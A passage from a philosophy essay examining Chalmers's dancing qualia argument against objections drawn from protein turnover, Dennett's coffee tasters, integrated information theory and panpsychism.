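In neurons grown from human stem cells, the median half-life of proteins was also around four days, but many histones, the proteins that DNA winds around, had half-lives of more than 20 days, according to *Multi-modal proteomic characterization of lysosomal function and proteostasis in progranulin-deficient neurons*. Protein lifetimes also vary with brain region and age. *DELTA*, a study of mouse brains, found that the median lifetime of one protein in the nuclei of neurons ranged from 9.2 to 15.2 days across brain regions. *Ageing promotes microglial accumulation of slow-degrading synaptic proteins* (2026) reports that the half-life of neuronal proteins in mice roughly doubles between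 the ages of 4 and 24 months.

The molecules in a brain move constantly, and the brain replaces them over days or weeks. If experience depended on their exact positions, it might change from moment to moment, and if it depended on which molecules were present, it would change gradually.

Drift is a problem for the fifth step. Suppose a month of protein turnover moved someone's experience of apples through all 30 just-noticeable steps from red to blue, at about one step a day. They almost certainly wouldn't notice, since most people miss a colour change that takes 16 seconds. Looking at an old photograph of an apple wouldn't help, because their experience of the photograph's red would have changed too. The noticing premise is plausible only for sudden changes, so it doesn't rule out this kind of drift. Yet hardly anyone believes that their colours drift by a step a day, so people must have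 some other reason for dismissing the idea.

### New molecules of the same kind

One such reason is that turnover replaces material with more of the same kind. "Experience depends on material detail" could mean that some material property matters or that all of them do. Chalmers's opponents need only the first claim, but the sceptical conclusion follows only if experience depends on a property that changes.

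An opponent can therefore tie experience to a stable kind of material. Mogensen's comparison with water and H2O fits this view. A lake is still water after a year of evaporation and rain, although many of its molecules are new. Likewise, a brain that has replaced its proteins is still neural tissue, unlike one full of silicon chips. If experience depends on neural tissue as such, replacing the proteins doesn't change what experience depends on.

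The third step has a related weakness. Selection can keep a useless property steady if the property comes with a useful one. Blood is red because of the molecule that carries oxygen. Its redness does nothing for us, but blood has stayed red for as long as our ancestors have used that molecule. Genes that reliably build working neurons also reliably build them out of the same materials. If those materials affect experience, evolution has kept them steady as a side effect.

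On some biological views, turnover is even part of what makes a system conscious. In *Position: Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice*, Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026) take experience to be fundamental and self-maintaining life to be its necessary physical sign. They describe a subject as a living system that maintains itself against decay, even in dreamless sleep. Replacing worn-out proteins is one example of this self-maintenance, whereas a chip normally has to be repaired by someone else. On this view, replacing neurons with chips would gradually remove what experience depends on, however well each chip did its neuron's job.

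This gives a reason to think that Robot has no experience, but it leaves open what to say about Joe, who is halfway along. Mogensen suggests that it may be indeterminate whether Joe is conscious, and he notes that this answer works for any theory that requires a biological substrate, so it applies here too. A person with one small silicon circuit is still a living, self-maintaining organism, and so presumably still a subject, but the view doesn't obviously determine whether they see an apple as red or blue.

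Believers in inverted qualia therefore need to tie colour experience to something more specific than life or neural tissue. If replacing neurons with silicon changes red experiences to blue ones, we would expect smaller changes of material to produce smaller changes in experienced colour. The chemistry of a living brain does vary a little with region and age, which gives some force to Chalmers's worry that our experiences could be changing unnoticed now.

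The changes could still be very small. Suppose silicon shifts the colour by 30 steps, and the ordinary variation in a brain's chemistry is a thousandth as large as the difference between neurons and silicon. If the shift in colour is roughly proportional to the difference in material, ordinary variation shifts it by 0.03 of a step. Experience would then be changing unnoticed all the time, but nobody would find this alarming or surprising. Ordinary variation would make experience switch back and forth between red and blue only if experience were far more sensitive to small chemical differences than to large ones.

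### Is function the only principled place to draw the line?

Chalmers would object that the opponent's line is arbitrary. He sees no principled reason why a change from neurons to silicon should matter when a change from one neural arrangement to another doesn't, and he thinks "the only place to draw a principled line is at the functional level".

The opponent can separate the two cases by material. Chemists distinguish water from other liquids by what it is made of, and that distinction isn't arbitrary merely because it isn't functional. But a distinction that is principled in chemistry can still be irrelevant to experience, so an opponent who says only "neural tissue" needs to explain why this kind of material produces experience. There is currently no generally accepted explanation of that, or of why functional organization produces experience.

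Drawing the line at functional organization is also less definite than it sounds, because any system has different functional organizations at different levels of detail. If the description includes individual molecules, moving one molecule changes the organization. Chalmers avoids this by choosing a level just detailed enough to determine what the system is disposed to do. This choice makes sense to someone who already thinks a change in experience must be noticeable, since noticing a change affects what the system is disposed to do, but for anyone else it is only one of several options.

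Chalmers's point is strongest against someone who says only that something about the brain's physical makeup must matter, without specifying what. That person can't rule out that the relevant property changes every second.

### The world created five minutes ago

Chalmers's comparison of dancing qualia with a world created five minutes ago draws on a hypothesis that Bertrand Russell made famous. The world would have begun complete with fossils, history books and people who seem to remember their childhoods, so nothing in it would reveal its age. A similar hypothesis is that you are a brain in a vat, and a computer sends your nerves the signals that a body and its surroundings would have sent. The three hypotheses threaten different beliefs:

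| Hypothesis | What people would be wrong about | What they could still be right about |
|---|---|---|
| The world is five minutes old | Nearly everything about the past | Their surroundings and present experiences |
| You are a brain in a vat | Your body and surroundings | Your experiences, past and present |
| Your qualia are dancing | How your experiences compare from one moment to the next | Your surroundings and what happened in the past |

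Unlike the other two, the last hypothesis casts doubt on what we know about our own experiences. Dennett (1988) remarks in *Quining Qualia* that Descartes tried to doubt everything he could but never doubted that his conscious experiences had qualia. Even if a demon had invented the whole world, the hallucination would still look and feel a certain way. Someone with dancing qualia could still be right about how things look at this instant, but they couldn't trust their sense that things looked the same a second ago.

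People usually dismiss the five-minute world because it explains nothing and requires an enormous coincidence, since fossils, tree rings and memories would all have to match a past that never occurred. Taking it seriously would also undermine the evidence for almost everything else. The brain in a vat avoids the coincidence because a computer produces the match, but it adds a computer and someone to build it to explain what an ordinary world explains without either. Other philosophers think we should trust memory and perception by default, and that a story about how they could be wrong doesn't remove that trust unless we have some reason to believe the story.

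None of these reasons involves noticing. Nobody could tell if the world had begun five minutes ago, yet we still feel entitled to believe that it didn't. So Chalmers seems wrong that someone who gives up the noticing premise has no defence left. An opponent who ties experience to neural tissue can say that we have no reason to think our experiences are dancing, and that we should trust our memories unless we have grounds to doubt them.

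Not everyone can use this defence, though. Dancing qualia would require neither a coincidence nor hidden machinery. If experience depended on some molecular property that changes every second, we should expect our reports to stay the same, because function doesn't change. Someone who holds such a theory can't dismiss its main consequence as far-fetched, just as a geologist couldn't if their theory implied that the Earth was five minutes old. The sensible response would be to give up the theory.

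We can also learn little about altered brains from our trust in ordinary experience. Someone may be sure that the colours they see are stable in a brain made of neurons and still think that a silicon circuit would change them, just as a hiker can trust a compass and still think that a magnet could disturb it. To rule out such a change, one would need to know that silicon differs from neurons only in ways that make no difference within ordinary brains, and the two sides disagree about whether this is true. Confidence in stable experience is evidence against theories on which we should expect our colours to vary, but it is not evidence that dancing qualia are nomologically impossible.

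### Chase and Sanborn

Dennett would reject the hypothesis for another reason. In "Quining Qualia" he argues that it is confused to think of qualia as properties that could change without anyone being able to tell.

One of his examples involves two coffee tasters, Chase and Sanborn, who make sure that Maxwell House coffee tastes the same every year. Both loved the coffee when they started, but about six years later neither likes it. Chase says the coffee tastes the same as ever but he has become a more sophisticated drinker. Sanborn says his standards haven't changed, but something has gone wrong with his taste buds or some later stage of tasting, so the coffee no longer tastes to him as it did. He adds that he can't detect any change from day to day.

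Either man could be wrong. The taste may have shifted gradually for Chase without him noticing, or Sanborn may be misremembering how good the coffee used to be, like someone who revisits a childhood classroom and is surprised by how small the desks are. Both could also be partly right.

Tests could help a little. If Chase can't recognize a coffee he tasted a few minutes ago, we have little reason to trust his claim about how it tasted six years ago. But any test of what he says or does reveals only the combined effect of how the coffee tastes to him and how he reacts to that taste. His introspection has the same limitation, so Dennett thinks outside observers will generally have better evidence than Chase has.

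Brain science wouldn't necessarily settle the matter. Suppose surgeons cross the connections from Chase's taste buds, so that sugar tastes salty, and he later adapts so completely that he passes every test. Perhaps sugar tastes sweet to him again, or perhaps it still tastes salty but his memories of sugar have changed to match. Physiologists could find out exactly how his brain had adjusted the comparison with memory and still not know whether the taste comes before or after that comparison. Dennett argues that changes in qualia would be either "entirely beyond our ken" or something we could at best infer from the outside, as we infer a change in room temperature. Since qualia are supposed to be properties we know directly, he concludes there are none.

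For Chalmers's hypothesis, this means that nothing changes when the molecules move or the switch flips. The person's reactions, memories and dispositions are what they would have been otherwise, and no further property could have turned from red to blue. Organizational invariance then follows almost immediately, but so does the stronger claim that experience is nothing beyond such facts, which Chalmers rejects.

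The story of the coffee tasters supports this conclusion less than it might seem to. Chase's account describes a change in how his brain judges a taste, while Sanborn's describes a change in how his brain produces it. A functionalist can therefore say there is a fact about which man is right, even if it is hard to discover. In the dancing case, function is the same on either hypothesis, so a functionalist would have nothing to discover.

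Dennett also has to justify the step from "nobody could tell" to "nothing has changed". The second doesn't automatically follow from the first. No one could tell whether the world began five minutes ago, yet a world that did would plainly differ from one that is billions of years old. Dennett's more specific reason for the step is that qualia are *by definition* directly known to their subject. A defender of qualia can drop this part of the definition and mean only what an experience is like, as Chalmers does. Dennett doubts that this milder notion means anything definite once its defenders have given up the traditional one.

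Many people will find that answer unsatisfying. *Consciousness, AI, and the Limits of Scientific Explanation* (2026) describes the near-universal response to Dennett as a feeling that seeing red involves something more than a functional state, namely the redness. Dennett replies that this feeling isn't evidence, and the paper raises the question of what first-person reports would then be evidence of. In the dancing case, this question is more awkward for Dennett's critics than for Dennett, because if redness can become blueness without affecting what anyone thinks or says, the critics' own reports aren't good evidence about it.

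### If qualia affect the brain

One could agree with Dennett that unnoticed dancing doesn't happen, but for almost the opposite reason. In *On the Causal Efficacy of Qualia*, Brownstein (2025) argues that qualia exist and act on the physical world. Brownstein reasons that since people write and talk about the blueness of the ocean, information about blueness must somehow get into the world. The paper proposes that qualia help select which of several physically possible outcomes a quantum event has, and so influence how neurons fire. If so, it is unclear whether a brain with altered qualia would keep working as before.

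On this proposal, flipping Chalmers's switch might change the experience from red to blue, but the blue would affect the neurons differently, and the person could say "It's gone blue!" So the silicon circuit would not have been a true replacement. Molecular changes in an ordinary brain could not cause significant unnoticed changes in experience either, because any significant change would affect what the person does.

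This would support organizational invariance, though it may look like an objection to Chalmers. If every difference in qualia makes a difference to function, then two functionally identical systems can't differ in their qualia. Brownstein doubts that ordinary computer circuits can be conscious, which is compatible with organizational invariance if no such circuit could be an isomorph of a brain.

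In quantum mechanics, the Born rule gives the probability of each outcome. Brownstein accepts that this rule might have to be modified if qualia influence the outcomes. The argument for modifying it rests on the difficulty of explaining how people can talk about qualia, not on any measurement that conflicts with the rule. Most physicalists would explain this talk by the brain processes that produce it.

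### Integrated information theory

Tononi and Koch's integrated information theory is the best-known scientific theory that seems to allow dancing qualia. According to the theory, a system is conscious to the extent that it generates more information as a whole than its parts generate separately. Tononi calls this extra information integrated information, or Φ (phi). To calculate Φ, one divides the system into parts in the way that makes the least difference and measures how much information is lost. If some division loses none, Φ is zero.

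The theory also holds that only a *complex*, a set of elements with more integrated information than any overlapping set, has an experience of its own. On this theory, the character of that experience, such as whether it is of red or of blue, depends on the structure of causes and effects within the complex. The glossary of *Consciousness: Here, There but Not Everywhere* (2014) uses "quale" for this whole structure.

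Φ depends heavily on feedback, in which elements affect each other. A system in which signals only move forward has zero Φ, even if it gives the same outputs as one with feedback. For example, the device that rings a bell at every fourth knock reuses its two components at every knock. For a fixed number of knocks, say twelve, an engineer could instead build twelve pairs of components in a row, with each pair passing the count to the next. The bell would still ring at the fourth, eighth and twelfth knocks, but no component would influence its own later state.

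Cerullo (2015), in *The Problem with Phi*, applies Chalmers's arguments to integrated information theory. He imagines tiny robots that can take over from neurons and hand control back. The robots send their signals by radio to a conventional computer, which runs a feed-forward program and sends back the right responses. This arrangement has no integrated information, so the theory implies that switching control between a group of neurons and their robots would make particular qualia disappear and reappear while the person's behaviour stays the same. The 2018 review *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* agrees that the theory is committed to a possibility that Chalmers's arguments are meant to rule out.

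Cerullo describes the subject as aware of these changes but unable to report them. Searle's trapped patient is in the same position, so Chalmers's objection to Searle also applies here. The argument is better without this addition, since the theory implies that the experience changes while the person's judgments stay the same.

However, what replaces the neurons matters a lot. In Chalmers's original series, every chip sits where a neuron was and exchanges signals with its neighbours. Cerullo himself reports that Tononi and Koch think an electronic device with connections and dynamics like the brain's would be conscious. If the chips copy the brain's physical pattern of causes closely enough, integrated information theory predicts no dancing qualia.

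The conflict arises when a conventional computer simulates the brain. A feed-forward program isn't a functional isomorph in Chalmers's sense because its components differ and affect one another differently, as in the row of twelve pairs. He could therefore accept that its experience differs. But he also thinks that a system keeps its experiences when one person carries out all its operations with marks on paper, provided the causal organization survives. An ordinary simulation that updates a record for each neuron would presumably qualify too, and Tononi and Koch deny that such a simulation has the brain's experience. So their theory conflicts with organizational invariance over which physical systems really have a brain's causal structure, not over whether neurons are special.

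This also means that the theory gives little support to the sceptical hypothesis, since swapping one protein molecule for another of the same kind doesn't change the pattern of causes. Schwitzgebel has pointed out a stranger possibility, which Cerullo repeats. On this theory, only the system with the most integrated information has an experience. A person could therefore lose consciousness at once if a tiny organism became part of their brain, because the slightly larger system would have the experience instead. Its defenders therefore can't rely on people being able to notice what happens to their own consciousness.

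Murray Shanahan's *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* applies the problem to the theory's advocates by making Tononi the patient who keeps insisting that he is conscious. Nanobots have transferred the work of his neurons to an external computer without his knowledge. Someone then shows this Twin Tononi a scan of his inactive neurons. If he accepts the scan and can't bring himself to deny his own consciousness, he has to give up his objection to functionalism. The real Tononi would have to reply that his twin is wrong about being conscious.

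Shanahan asks what entitles the real Tononi to be more confident than his twin. People don't find out that they are conscious by measuring the Φ of their brains. Tononi's high Φ and his twin's low Φ play no part in producing their claims to be conscious, which come from matching chains of causes and effects. Tononi and Koch say the theory starts from certainty about one's own consciousness, but the theory makes that certainty hard to explain.

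Shanahan also imagines a reversible case of turning Tononi into his twin, torturing the twin, and then switching back to neurons. The restored Tononi has vivid memories of agony, although by his own theory he felt nothing. He could say that the memories are false but horrible to have. So Shanahan offers him $10,000 to repeat the process, with the memories erased before the switch back. A convinced advocate of the theory should gladly accept, but Shanahan suggests that nobody would.

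That is probably right, but refusing isn't much of an admission. If Tononi thought there was even a 5 percent chance that his theory was wrong, he could reasonably turn down $10,000 to avoid a 5 percent risk of torture. Advocates of the theory have also been willing to accept consequences that others find absurd. Tononi granted the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that a large enough grid of simple logic gates would have more integrated information than a human brain, and answered that common sense can't be used to challenge the theory. He could answer Chalmers the same way.

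### Panpsychism

Chalmers is sympathetic to panpsychism, the view that mind is a basic feature of the world and exists throughout it. In *What Panpsychists Should Reject*, Sebastián argues that Chalmers can't comfortably combine this view with organizational invariance.

Sebastián discusses a moderate version of panpsychism, on which particles needn't be conscious themselves but have an inner nature that gives rise to consciousness when they are arranged in the right way. Physics describes how particles behave but not what they are in themselves, so they could have such a nature. The view also offers a reply to the zombie argument. A world that fits all of our physics yet contains no experience may be possible, but only because its particles have a different inner nature. It would therefore not be a complete copy of ours.

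Sebastián then imagines a mixed world with both kinds of particle. The particles behave identically, so no experiment in this world could tell them apart. Marta lives there, and her brain is made entirely of the kind that supports experience. She has a terrible headache. Surgeons use the inert kind to build a copy of the circuit responsible for her pain, then connect the two circuits to a switch. When they flip it, the pain disappears, but Marta notices no change, even though she is concentrating on her headache as hard as she can.

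Sebastián argues that if panpsychism is true, we can't tell whether we live in a uniform world or a mixed one. Anyone who rejects Marta's case as incredible should therefore reject panpsychism, and panpsychists lose their reason for thinking that dancing qualia don't occur in our world. Philosophers call this an undercutting defeater because it removes the support for a belief without showing that the belief is false.

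In a mixed world, Marta's experiences could change even without surgery. Ordinary turnover would gradually replace the particles in her brain with particles from her food, and her headaches could fade over a few weeks while she went on complaining about them. So panpsychism seems to revive the sceptical hypothesis in a form that the appeal to neural tissue doesn't address.

A panpsychist can reply that the mixed world is like the world created five minutes ago. It is simpler to suppose that all electrons have the same inner nature than that they come in two kinds which happen to behave identically. Sebastián's answer to this kind of reply is that we can ignore the possibility that the sun won't rise when deciding whether to pack an umbrella, but not when arguing with Hume about whether nature is uniform. Likewise, he thinks, we can't ignore mixed worlds when the subject is panpsychism.

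Sebastián's principle seems too demanding. It says that a fact is no evidence for a hypothesis if there is a relevant world in which the fact holds and the hypothesis is false. If every world that fits our physics is relevant, hardly anything counts as evidence, because the facts we use to support a hypothesis rarely rule out every alternative. He also suggests a probabilistic version, but it still requires the evidence to favour the hypothesis in every relevant world. A panpsychist who thinks simplicity is a guide to truth has some reason to prefer the uniform world, even though no experiment could confirm it.

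Sebastián's other argument doesn't depend on mixed worlds. Suppose we replace someone's neurons with transistors, vacuum tubes or people that have the same causal relations. These contain different numbers of particles in different arrangements. If the experience changes, organizational invariance is false. If it stays the same, the particles seem to contribute nothing to what the experience is like, which a panpsychist wouldn't expect.

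One can make the choice clearer by writing the experience $E$ as

$$E = f(O, I, A),$$

where $O$ is the functional organization, $I$ is the inner nature of the particles and $A$ is their number and detailed arrangement. In a uniform world $I$ is the same everywhere, so it can contribute to every experience without ever causing two isomorphs to differ. That answers part of Sebastián's argument. But organizational invariance also requires $A$ to make no difference once $O$ is fixed, and it is hard to see why it wouldn't if experience comes from the particles. In a living brain, $A$ changes every moment. A panpsychist who lets it matter has no stable kind of tissue to appeal to, and is the opponent against whom Chalmers's sceptical argument works best.

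Sebastián also reports that Chalmers is no longer moved by the dancing qualia argument, which explains why he now ranks it below the fading argument. Impressed by research on change blindness, Chalmers has conceded that it is "something less than a reductio". In a discussion that Sebastián describes, he said that the person with the switch makes only momentary errors, and that the massive switching in the brain at that moment would explain them well. Joe's errors are huge and never stop. (Sebastián points out that one can give Marta an error of Joe's kind by leaving the inert circuit connected.)

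The explanation from massive switching doesn't apply to ordinary brains, where molecules move and proteins wear out but no one swaps one circuit for another. If our experiences were changing all day, we would continually fail to notice, with no such switching to explain why. Chalmers can therefore accept that the person with the switch misses the changes and still find it incredible that the rest of us miss such changes too.
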